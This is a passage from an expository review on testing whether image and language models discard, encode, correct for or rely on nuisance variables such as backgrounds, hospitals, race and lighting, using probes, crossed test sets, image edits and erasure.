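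A new head can also leave some of the reliance in place. Chew and Wang measured this on images that joined a photograph of an object to a handwritten digit correlated with the object's class. They recorded how much the output changed when they swapped only the object and when they swapped only the digit, then calculated the object's share of the sum of the two changes. The share was 69.9% with the original head and 81.6% with a new one. A network trained without the correlation reached 95.6%, so the new head closed less than half of the gap.

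Chew and Wang blame the averaging step just before the head. The object and the digit often activated the same channels at different positions, and averaging over positions mixed them together. When they replaced the average with a learned weighting of positions and fitted both the weighting and the head to balanced data, the object's share rose to 95.2%. The network had kept the object and the digit separate until the averaging step, but a probe or head that received only the average could not use that separation.

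*Freeze then Train* (2022) shows that, roughly, ordinary training is guaranteed to produce features good enough for retraining the head only when the real feature predicts the label with less noise than the spurious one. Kirichenko and colleagues found an extreme case in which the task was to tell cars from trucks, but a simple digit always matched the label. The network learned too little about the vehicles for a new head to do the task well.

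Results on medical photographs are harder to interpret. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, classified skin lesions as benign or malignant. Nearly half of the benign training images showed a coloured patch stuck to the skin, and no malignant image did. They pasted patches into some malignant images to fit and test a new last layer.

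| Test images | Accuracy with original head | Accuracy with new head |
|---|---|---|
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, pasted patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, real patch | 100% | 95.8% |

Le and colleagues conclude that retraining helps the worst group but leaves the model susceptible to the patch. In activation maps, they found that the new head still used some units that responded to both lesions and patches. But in the table, the original head missed about a third of malignant lesions with or without a patch, which suggests that the patch was not its main problem with them. It perhaps missed so many because only 12% of the training images were malignant. The new head recognised malignant lesions better when they had a patch, even though patches were associated with benign lesions in the training set. It may have learned to tell pasted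 patches from real ones, since every patch on a malignant lesion was pasted in.

### Removing units that respond to the background

If a network stored the background in separate units, an engineer could delete them. Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations*, tried this on three pretrained networks, without training any of them on Waterbirds. They estimated how strongly each pixel affected each unit, then scored each unit by subtracting the average effect of the background pixels from that of the bird pixels. They kept only the highest-scoring units and fitted a head to the normal, unbalanced training set.

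With ResNet-50, keeping the top 100 of 2,048 units raised accuracy on the worst combination from 60.2% to 67.7%. As a control, the representation was rotated at random before units were chosen. A rotation preserves all the information a linear head can use but spreads it over different units. Selecting units then no longer helped, and the top 300 gave 55.8%. So the background directions in ResNet-50 were at least partly aligned with individual units.

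In DINOv2, keeping the top units lowered accuracy. The units' scores differed less, and rotating the representation first made much less difference. Its background directions therefore seem to be spread across many units, each of which also carries information about the bird.

Bird and background may still be separable in DINOv2. Darbinyan and colleagues also learned a linear transformation that split each representation into bird, background and remaining parts. They trained it on data resampled so that each combination of bird and background was equally common. A head that used only the bird part did better than unit removal in both DINOv2 and ResNet-50, reaching 78.7% in ResNet-50. Failing to find background units is therefore weak evidence that a head can't avoid the background, since a head can use any direction in the representation.

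Language researchers had already pointed out that decoding a property with a probe doesn't show that the model uses it. In the 2021 work that Belinkov describes, Ravichander and colleagues also used artificial tasks in which a property varied at random and was irrelevant to the answer, and models still encoded it well above chance. In the same year, Elazar and colleagues removed properties such as part of speech from the language model BERT by repeatedly training a linear probe and deleting the direction it used. They then measured how much worse BERT became at predicting missing words. The probe's accuracy on a property did not indicate how much removing that property would hurt BERT's predictions.

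### Race in medical scans

Reliance is harder to test in medical scans, because researchers can't swap a patient's race or hospital in an image as they can swap the background behind a bird. In 2022, Gichoya and colleagues reported that networks could identify patients' recorded race from chest X-rays with an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.99, although doctors know of no way to see it. Body-mass index alone gave an AUROC of 0.55 and the patients' diseases gave 0.61, so these obvious proxies didn't explain the result.

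Gichoya and colleagues trained their networks to predict race, so their result shows that the scans contain information about race. A network trained to detect disease might discard that information, or encode it without it affecting the disease predictions. To find out, researchers often freeze a disease classifier and train a new head on it to predict race. Glocker and colleagues argued in 2023 that even if the new head predicts race well, this cannot show that the disease predictions use race.

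They also compared the classifiers' error rates between racial groups, which seems to be more direct evidence. The differences shrank but did not disappear when they resampled the test patients to make the groups more alike in respects such as age and disease prevalence. Some of the apparent effect of race therefore came from the makeup of the test set.

In 2024, Yang and colleagues found that, across many networks trained on medical images, those that encoded a demographic attribute more strongly tended to have larger fairness gaps, meaning differences in error rates between groups. This makes it more plausible that disease classifiers use demographic shortcuts, but it doesn't refute Glocker and colleagues. Age, for example, is easy to read from a chest X-ray and also affects how common diseases are and how they look. A network could therefore encode age strongly and make more errors on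 older patients without using age as a shortcut.

### The hospital a slide came from

Pathologists diagnose cancer from thin slices of tissue stained pink and purple. Hospitals differ in their stains and scanners, which can give their images obviously different tints. In examples from *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026), images of the same kinds of tissue are markedly more purple from one centre than from another. The hospital is therefore a nuisance variable that partly resembles the colour of the light in colour constancy.

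Pathology foundation models are large networks trained on many slides for general use, usually with a small new head added for each task. In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) tested ten of them on 2,000 small image patches covering five types of cancer and five medical centres. Using logistic regression on the representation of one model, Phikon-v2, they identified the centre 99.3% of the time but the type of cancer only 83% of the time.

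A high score for decoding the hospital does not necessarily result from training. *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (2026) found that the scanning site was at least as easy to decode from an untrained network's response to brain scans (a score of 0.98) as from a trained network's (0.94). Statistically removing the effects of age, sex and diagnosis lowered the untrained network's score only to 0.93, so these differences between patients explained little of it.

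To see whether the centre affected predictions, de Jong and colleagues classified each patch by its nearest neighbours in the representation and examined the errors. They used two types of cancer for which all five centres had supplied slides. If the centre had no influence, about 20% of the misleading neighbours would come from the same centre as the misclassified patch. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest misleading neighbours came from the same centre. This is much better evidence of reliance than the probe's 99.3%, but only for classifiers that compare whole representations, as in the earlier tests of camera traces.

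Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology*, built a larger benchmark, PathoROB. It covers 28 kinds of tissue or disease and 34 centres, according to *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026). Its robustness index measures how far biology outweighs the centre in determining which patches a model treats as similar. According to the summary in *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), 20 models scored between 0.463 and 0.877, and none was fully robust. Accuracy still dropped across centres after Kömen and colleagues both standardised the stain colours and corrected the representations for differences between centres.

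A trained classifier can also rely on the hospital a sample came from. analytica-world's *Hospital "Fingerprint" Helps AI Identify Misdiagnoses in Cancer Tissue* describes a case from this research in which a model classified a clearly malignant sample as healthy. The model had learned to associate the sample's hospital with healthy tissue because that hospital had previously supplied almost nothing else.

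But most of a model's information about the hospital may have no effect on a given task. Vanchhay, Hussain and colleagues (2026), in *With foundation-model features, aggregator complexity does not improve cross-hospital discrimination*, tested classifiers for stomach cancer on 5,036 slides from five Korean hospitals, training each classifier on four hospitals and testing it on the fifth. They then subtracted each hospital's average representation from all of its slides and retrained the classifiers. A simple classifier's accuracy at naming the hospital fell from 91.0% to 70.9%, where always guessing the largest hospital would give 52%. The AUROC for cancer went from 0.820 to 0.827, a difference that could be due to chance. Stronger corrections reduced accuracy at naming the hospital to between 57% and 59%, and did no better at detecting cancer.

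Vanchhay and colleagues infer that the remaining hospital information is irrelevant to the task. The AUROC within one hospital is a poor test of this because it depends only on the order of the scores. If a hospital's stain added 0.3 to the cancer score of all its slides, the malignant slides would still score above the normal ones as often as before. The hospital's AUROC wouldn't change, but many more normal slides could cross the threshold for a cancer diagnosis. An AUROC calculated over all five hospitals together would be sensitive to such a shift, and it didn't improve significantly either. But each hospital's scores came from a separately trained classifier, so differences between the classifiers could have hidden an improvement.

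### Is unused information still a risk?

Even if the current head ignores the hospital, a head fitted later to the same representation may not. Developers reuse foundation models for tasks that their makers didn't plan for, often with whatever data they have. If most of the cancer cases in those data come from one hospital, and the representation still encodes the hospital, a new head can learn to predict cancer from it.

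In an experiment by Darbinyan and colleagues, background information was harmless until a head was fitted to biased data. Their ResNet-50 had never trained on Waterbirds, yet a head fitted to the normal training set scored only 60.2% on the worst combination of bird and background. Heads fitted to the same kind of representation, but with equal numbers of land and water backgrounds, averaged 82.9%.

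A weak spurious correlation may do little harm. O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan (2024), in *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations*, trained networks to name simple shapes that appeared in their usual positions in about 60% of the training images. The representation encoded position to some extent, and the networks came close to labelling some non-square shapes as squares when they appeared where squares usually did. Even so, these networks did slightly better on a balanced test than networks trained without the correlation. Accuracy suffered only when the correlation was stronger.

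Yang and colleagues' results also support removing the information. When they tested their medical networks on data from new places, those that encoded less about patients' demographics were often the fairest. Methods that had closed the fairness gap on the original data did not reliably keep it closed elsewhere. A developer who can balance the data for each new head has less need to remove the information, but balancing requires enough cases of each kind from each hospital, and there may be too few for rare diseases.

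The main objection to removing a spurious cue is that doing so can also remove useful information. In pathology, the losses measured so far are small. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) raised the average robustness index of every model it tested, by between 0.048 and 0.366. On one of the benchmark's datasets, however, the patches most similar to a given patch shared its class slightly less often after fine-tuning. An extra training step in *HERO* (2026) raised the index from 0.881 to 0.892 but lowered a score for predicting gene activity from 0.414 to 0.404.

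Discounting a nuisance variable could do more harm when the variable is informative. *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology* (2026) points out that a hospital's visual signature comes partly from real biological differences between its patients and other hospitals' patients. A method that made all hospitals look alike could erase some of those differences. Age is also informative, since a doctor would rightly consider it when judging how likely a disease is. Kirichenko and colleagues found a small loss of accuracy on ordinary photographs when they trained a head to depend less on the background, because the background of a normal photograph gives some information about the object in it.

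A model may also need the nuisance variable to correct for it. Vanchhay and colleagues could subtract a hospital's average only because they knew which hospital each slide came from. When they subtracted each slide's own average instead, the AUROC was 0.817, compared with 0.820 with no correction. The difference is tiny, but a loss is expected because the tumour itself shifts the average of a slide it fills, so subtracting that average removes some of the evidence for cancer. Assuming that every scene averages out to grey causes the same problem in colour vision.

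Vanchhay and colleagues got the hospital from the scanner's records, but a network without such records has to work out the tint from the image. Removing all information about the tint before the network has corrected for it would make the correction fail, much as DeepCC failed when its object and background were under different lights. This is less of a concern at the last layer, where the network has already made any correction it will make. Developers also attach new heads at the last layer, so it is the best place to remove a cue with no legitimate use in their intended tasks.

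## Which tests together separate the possible cases?

No single test separates the four cases, but six tests run in order separate most of them.

1. Test the model on every combination of class and nuisance variable, to see whether its output depends on the nuisance.
2. Train probes for the nuisance within each class, to see whether the representation encodes it.
3. Train a probe for the class under one value of the nuisance and test it under another, to see whether the class code stays the same.
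4. Compare the nuisance direction with the head, to see why the output does or doesn't depend on the nuisance.
5. Edit the images, to tell correction from reliance.
6. Erase the nuisance signal and repeat the measurements, to see whether the model uses it.

An invented classifier shows what each test would find. It sorts waterbirds, which in this example are bluish grey, from landbirds, which are brown. The photographs show birds over water or land, under a bluish or a yellowish light. The last representation has three numbers:

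- plumage = 2s + l
- tint = l
- background = n

Here s is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, l is +1 for bluish light and −1 for yellowish light, and n is +1 for water and −1 for land. Each number has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. Bluish light raises the plumage number because it makes every bird look bluer. The head computes plumage − tint + background, which equals 2s + n before noise, and answers "waterbird" when the result is positive. So this classifier corrects for the light and relies on the background.

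### Every combination of bird, background and light

On the crossed test set, the invented classifier misclassifies 12% of the birds when bird and background conflict and 0.03% when they agree, under either light. Average outputs are more sensitive than error counts and follow the same pattern, since they are 2 higher on water than on land and equal under the two lights.

Kumar and colleagues propose a measure of reliance based on such error rates. They divide the model's accuracy on the rare combinations by the accuracy of a clean classifier, which is trained on data where the nuisance has only one value, and subtract the result from 1. A head that computed plumage − tint would be right 99.8% of the time here, so the invented classifier's score is 1 − 87.6/99.8, or about 0.12.

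This test is worth running first, because the model may not have learned the shortcut at all. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) dropped a planned Waterbirds evaluation of methods for removing spurious cues. DINOv2, SigLIP and a standard vision transformer did not seem to have picked up the correlation, which left the measure too noisy to use.

A stable output rules out reliance in those photographs but leaves the other three cases open.

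### Probing the nuisance, then the class

Within each kind of bird, the best linear probe correctly identifies the light 99.8% of the time and the background 97.7% of the time. The model has discarded neither variable, and the light is easier to decode even though it doesn't affect the model's answers.

A bird probe trained on land is more than 99% accurate on water. A bird probe trained under yellowish light is only 75% accurate under bluish light, because it misclassifies half of the landbirds. As in the earlier (s + b, b) example, the bluish light raises the plumage number but the probe's threshold stays the same. Cross-condition decoding therefore succeeds for the background, which the head relies on, and fails for the light, which the head corrects for.

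Bernardi and colleagues used this kind of decoding to study how neurons represent a rule. Two monkeys saw one of four images and had to release a button or keep holding it. The right response to each image, and whether it earned a reward, depended on which of two contexts applied. The context switched without warning after 50 to 70 trials. The experimenters trained a linear decoder to identify the context from some types of trial, such as the rewarded ones, and tested it on the types they had left out. They averaged the results over every way of splitting the trial types and called this measure cross-condition generalisation performance.

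After an image appeared, an ordinary decoder could identify the context from neurons in one part of the prefrontal cortex with about 90% accuracy, but cross-condition decoding was at chance. This can happen if each type of trial produces its own unrelated pattern of activity. With enough neurons, a decoder trained on every type of trial can separate the two contexts, but training on only some types doesn't help it identify the context in the others.

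Two different codes can both give high cross-condition performance. In a clustered code, every trial from one context produces the same activity apart from noise, so a decoder can recover only the context. In the square arrangement described earlier, a decoder can also recover whether the trial is rewarded. High cross-condition performance in decoding the bird therefore can't show whether the background is still encoded.

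Also running the test in the other direction, by decoding the background across kinds of bird, helps to tell these codes apart. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) argues that a model's readouts can work perfectly on unseen combinations of concepts only if its code is factorised.

Bernardi and colleagues also trained a small network to report whether handwritten digits from 1 to 8 were odd or even, and whether they were small or large. Eight digits can be divided into two equal groups in 35 ways. A linear decoder could read all 35 divisions from the last hidden layer, so ordinary decoding could not identify the two that the network had been trained to report. Those two were the only ones for which decoding transferred to new digits.

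### Comparing the nuisance with the head

In the invented classifier, changing the light moves the representation along (1, 1, 0), and changing the background moves it along (0, 0, 1). The dot products of these directions with the head's weights, (1, −1, 1), are 0 and 1, respectively. These values add no information beyond the average outputs from the crossed test set.

The geometry also explains the zero. Changing the kind of bird moves the representation along (1, 0, 0), 45 degrees from the light's direction, and the head's negative weight on the tint cancels the overlap. If the class and nuisance directions overlap but the output doesn't depend on the nuisance, the head is correcting for it.

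The nuisance direction in this comparison is the difference between average representations, which can be very different from the weights of a probe. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, explain why for probes that predict a continuous quantity by least squares. If the activity is described along uncorrelated directions, the probe's weight on each one is

weight = covariance with the target ÷ (variance + penalty)

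where an ordinary probe has a penalty of zero. A direction with a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5 gets a weight of 0.5. A nearly silent direction with a variance of 0.0001 and a covariance of 0.001 gets a weight of 10. With a penalty of 0.01, the weights become about 0.5 and 0.1. An ordinary probe can therefore point mostly along directions in which the activity hardly varies.

Emneby and colleagues tested whether such directions affect how the language model Llama-2-7B predicts the decade in which a person was born. They took the activity for one person's name, replaced its component along the probe's direction with the value from another person's name, and checked whether the predicted decade moved towards the other person's. Replacement along the ordinary probe's direction had no effect. That direction was 84.7 degrees from one they had found by searching directly for an effect on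 the output. The best probe with a penalty was 26.3 degrees from the direction found by that search, and replacements along this probe's direction roughly halved the error.

The ordinary probe also did badly on new names, so a check on held-out data would have raised suspicion. But in a smaller network trained on artificial sequences, the ordinary probe decoded held-out data about ten times more accurately than the best penalised probe and still had almost no effect on the output. The experimenters had to choose the penalty by its effect on the output, because choosing by accuracy would have favoured the wrong probe. These experiments didn't involve image classifiers, and most probes for nuisance variables use logistic regression, which the theory doesn't cover.

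Other work also finds that the direction that is easiest to decode from may not be the one that most affects the model's output. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), the direction with the strongest effect on a vision-language model identified the task with only 54.0% accuracy, while random directions averaged 82.5%. *Decodability is Not Causality* found that deleting features used by both the probe and the model changed the model's answers much more often than deleting features used by the probe alone.

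Earlier layers have no single set of head weights to compare with, so experimenters swap activity between images instead. Huang and Chang (2025) did this in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* with a vision transformer trained to count black shapes. The network represents each image patch as a list of numbers, called a token, and has a separate classification token that feeds the head. In the final layers, a probe could read the count from a shape's token with over 90% accuracy, but replacing that token with one from an image with a different count did not change the network's answer. In the middle layers, probes read the count poorly, but the same replacement could change the answer from one to two.

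The result for the final layers partly reflects the network's architecture, because few steps remain in which a patch's token could influence the classification token. Swapping a token also replaces everything it encodes, so Huang and Chang tested which locations matter at each layer, not which variables.

### Changing the light, or only the cue to it

A common way to look for shortcuts is to change something that shouldn't matter and see whether the model's answer changes. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) gives the usual interpretation that a model may have learned a shortcut if altering a non-causal feature flips its decision. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) notes that when accuracy drops in a changed context, researchers often describe the drop in terms of shortcuts.

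DeepCC showed that, under this interpretation, a model that corrects for the nuisance can appear to rely on it. Separating the two cases therefore requires two edits, one that changes the nuisance consistently across the whole image and one that changes only the cue to it.

Here l₁ is the light on the bird and l₂ is the light on its surroundings. The table shows how much the output changes when an edit turns yellowish light bluish. It compares the invented classifier with another that doesn't depend on the bird's tint but has learned to associate bluish surroundings with waterbirds. The table omits the background term because it stays the same.

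| Part of the image that changes | Corrects for the light (2s + l₁ − l₂) | Relies on the light (2s + l₂) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 0 | +2 |
| Surroundings only | −2 | +2 |
| Bird only | +2 | 0 |

The surroundings-only edit changes both outputs by the same amount. In the invented classifier, it cuts accuracy for waterbirds on land under yellowish light from 88% to 12%. Someone who ran only this edit would probably report that the classifier relies heavily on the light, and might then remove the tint signal that keeps its answers stable.

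The bird-only edit lets us calculate a constancy index for the classifier. If changing the bird's light raised the output by 2 and changing the surroundings lowered it by 1.6, the classifier would be correcting for 80% of the light's effect, an index of 0.8.

This test suits cameras, stains and X-ray machines because, like the light, they change the evidence about the class as well as the rest of the image. Changing the background usually doesn't affect that evidence, so the whole change and the cue-only change are the same edit, and a shift in the output is good evidence that the model relies on the background.

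If a cue-only edit has no effect, the system may be using other cues. In the outdoor scene of *Human-aligned evaluation of a pixel-wise DNN color constancy model*, keeping a bright object neutral when the light changed lowered people's constancy by 1.4 points, which was not distinguishable from zero. Recolouring the surfaces in the same scene lowered constancy by 67 points, which shows that people were still correcting for the light.

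A shift after a cue-only edit doesn't prove that the system estimates the illumination, either. Rutherford and Brainard (2002) had people adjust the illumination in one chamber until it matched that in another, then adjust a test patch until it looked as light as the patch in the other chamber. If people judged surfaces from an estimate of the illumination, the two patches should then have sent the same amount of light to the eye, but they did not. In a second experiment, changing the area immediately around a patch could alter how light the patch looked without altering how bright the illumination looked. A comparison with the neighbouring surface would explain this more easily than an estimate of the illumination would.

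Edits also need controls, because editing an image can change more than intended. A face-editing method described in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) changed hair colour, gender and make-up in a single edit. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) includes a sham edit, which replaces a background with another of the same kind, such as one lake with another. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) instructed an image editor to reproduce 500 pictures without changing them, and the resulting copies affected a model's answers much less than removing an object did.

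*Shift-Reliance Alignment* (2026) measures reliance as the error rate after a misleading edit minus the error rate after a matched control edit that doesn't mislead. For colour, a suitable control might be tinting the surroundings and then restoring them with the same software.

### Erasing the signal

An experimenter erases a direction u of length 1 by subtracting each representation's component along u and letting the rest of the network run. At the last layer, this changes the output by −(w·u)(u·h), where h is the representation and w is the head's weight vector, so the experimenter can calculate the effect from w and h. The effect of erasing u at an earlier layer has to be measured because nonlinear steps follow.

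The most useful thing to measure after erasing a nuisance variable is how much the output depends on it. Erasing the background number in the invented classifier cuts errors on conflicting photographs from 12% to 0.2% and raises errors on the others from 0.03% to 0.2%. The error rates are now the same, and the output no longer depends on the background, as expected when a model has been relying on it.

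Erasing the tint number has the opposite effect. The output becomes 2s + l + n, and the error rate for waterbirds on land goes from 12% under both lights to 50% under yellowish light and 0.2% under bluish light. When a model uses a signal to correct for a nuisance, erasing that signal makes the output depend more on the nuisance.

A whole-image change of light moves the representation along (1, 1, 0). The head gives this direction no net weight, so erasing it would leave every output unchanged, and the light would appear to have no effect. A surroundings-only edit moves the representation along (0, 1, 0), the signal the head uses for its correction, so this edit is a good way to find the direction to erase.

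Erasure can also reveal a correction that image edits would miss. In the earlier example, units that detect webbed feet also respond to ripples. Any edit that adds ripples raises both the webbed-feet signal and the ripple signal, and the output stays the same. Erasing only the ripple signal would expose the correction.

Erasure can remove class information and so damage a model that never used the nuisance. The earlier probe for the background gave a weight of 1 to the background's number and 0.125 to the bird's, so erasing its direction mixes the two numbers. A head that had used only the bird's number would then compute about 0.98 times the bird's number minus 0.12 times the background's, which makes it depend on the background. If birds and backgrounds are correlated, the one remaining direction still predicts the background through the kind of bird. A second probe would find that direction,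 and erasing it would leave nothing of either number.

Kumar and colleagues observed both problems in text classifiers. They trained the classifiers on data in which an unwanted concept never varied, so the classifiers could not learn to use it. To erase the concept, they then repeatedly trained a probe for it and deleted the probe's direction, as Elazar and colleagues had done with BERT. In an artificial task, accuracy eventually fell to the 50% expected from guessing. Stopping as soon as accuracy started to fall did not solve the problem. In one such case, changing the concept in the text shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 points, more than before the erasure.

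A drop in accuracy after erasure is therefore poor evidence that the model relies on the erased variable. Kumar and colleagues recommend first checking that the method does not make a classifier depend on the variable when it did not before. It also helps to estimate the nuisance direction from a balanced, crossed set of images, and to equalise the group means in one step, as LEACE does, instead of deleting one probe direction after another.

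The nuisance variable may survive in a nonlinear form that linear probes can't detect, as information about chest tubes did in He and colleagues' X-ray representations. According to *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), a model that continues to train under frequent erasure can keep using the variable through such a code, and this use can be detected only from the model's behaviour.

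**Unnatural activity.** Erasing the background number sets it to 0, halfway between its averages for water and land. Few photographs produce that value, so later layers may respond to it in ways they normally never would. Replacing the number with its value from another photograph, as Emneby and colleagues did for birth years, keeps each number within its usual range, but the combination can still be unnatural. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of activity that fills a disc. If the disc has a radius of 1, the points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are on its edge. Taking the first number from one and the second from the other gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, 1.41 from its centre.

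Grant and colleagues found that three common kinds of intervention push activity outside its natural range. This is harmless if the rest of the network responds as it normally would. But it can also activate pathways that normal inputs never use, and the model may then give the expected answer for the wrong reason.

Liu (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted such pathways in language models and developed a test that detects them from units with activity outside their usual range. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions seemed to depend on such pathways, but in one experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did. We don't know how common the problem is in vision models, so it would be sensible to compare edited activity with natural activity before interpreting an erasure result.

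### Reading the results together

The table below applies to a nuisance variable that affects the whole image, such as the light. "Output" refers to the crossed test set or a whole-image edit.

| Output | Probe for nuisance, within class | Class probe under new value | Cue-only edit | Most likely case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Fails | Works | No shift | Discarded |
| Stable | Works | Works | No shift | Encoded without effect |
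| Stable | Works | Fails | Shifts | Encoded and used to correct |
| Shifts | Works | Either | Shifts by a similar amount, same way | Relied on |
| Stable | Fails | Works | Shifts | Discarded after a comparison, as in a ratio code |
| Stable | Works | Works | Shifts | Ambiguous: corrected at an earlier layer, and the remaining signal may be unused |
| Shifts | Works | Either | Shifts the opposite way | Ambiguous: incomplete correction, or full correction plus a shortcut |
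| Shifts | Works | Either | No shift | Ambiguous: no correction, or the edit missed the cue |
| Shifts | Fails | Either | Either | The probe missed the signal |

Incomplete correction can produce the same formula as full correction plus a shortcut, just as leakage and reliance did earlier. For example, the output 2s + l₁ − 0.7l₂ could come from either, and no test on the finished model can tell which. Retraining the model on data in which the light and the kind of bird are uncorrelated might separate them, because only the shortcut should disappear.

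Overcorrection can look like reliance because the output shifts in the same direction whether the whole light changes or only the surroundings do. The sizes of the shifts usually distinguish the two. For example, the output of a classifier that computes 2s + l₁ − 1.2l₂ shifts by −0.4 when the whole light turns bluish and by −2.4 when only the surroundings do. With a plain shortcut, the output shifts by the same amount in both cases.

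The erasure test is most useful for the case in which the correction happened at an earlier layer. If erasing the nuisance signal at the last layer does not change the output, that layer's signal is unused. The experimenter can then repeat the erasure at earlier layers until the output starts to depend on the nuisance.

### Which steps work in a brain?

Experimenters can already do the first three steps in brains. Crossing surfaces with lights requires only the right images, and Bannert and Bartels did it in the scanner. Cross-condition decoding works in people as well as monkeys. In *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position* (2026), a decoder trained on gaze position transferred to the player's own position in a game (score 0.79) and to the position of the prey the player had chosen (0.62), but not to the position of the other prey (0.44).

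Experimenters cannot compare the nuisance direction with a readout in cortex as they can with a model's head, because no one knows which weighted sums of V4 activity later areas use. They can instead test whether a feature of the code predicts mistakes. Bernardi and colleagues found that cross-condition decoding of context was significantly worse on trials where the monkeys made errors, while ordinary decoding was not. The contrast is weaker than this suggests, because the average drops were similar (0.07 to 0.11 for cross-condition decoding and 0.05 to 0.07 for ordinary decoding) and the drops in ordinary decoding were measured much less precisely.

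Decoding alone can't show whether a brain signal causes a response. *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging* (2015) shows that a signal can help a decoder without causing the response, or vice versa. For example, if V1 influenced a colour judgement only through V4, a decoder with access to both areas might give V1 no weight.

Of the causal tests, image edits work best in brains, and colour scientists have used them for decades. Gegenfurtner and colleagues changed the light throughout an office, while the virtual-reality experiments changed single cues. Timing complicates the comparison with a frozen network, because people adapt and the network doesn't. In the virtual-reality experiments, participants had a minute to adapt to each light before choosing a lizard. If an experimenter changed the whole light slowly and the cue suddenly, a difference in the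 results might come from adaptation.

Strict erasure is currently possible only in networks. Damage to V1 or V4 removes every signal the area carries, including those about the surface colours the experimenter wants to measure. Stimulating chosen neurons is more selective, but it reaches only some of the cells that carry a signal about the light, and it can produce activity patterns that never occur naturally. In a network, an experimenter can at least check for such patterns by recording every unit.
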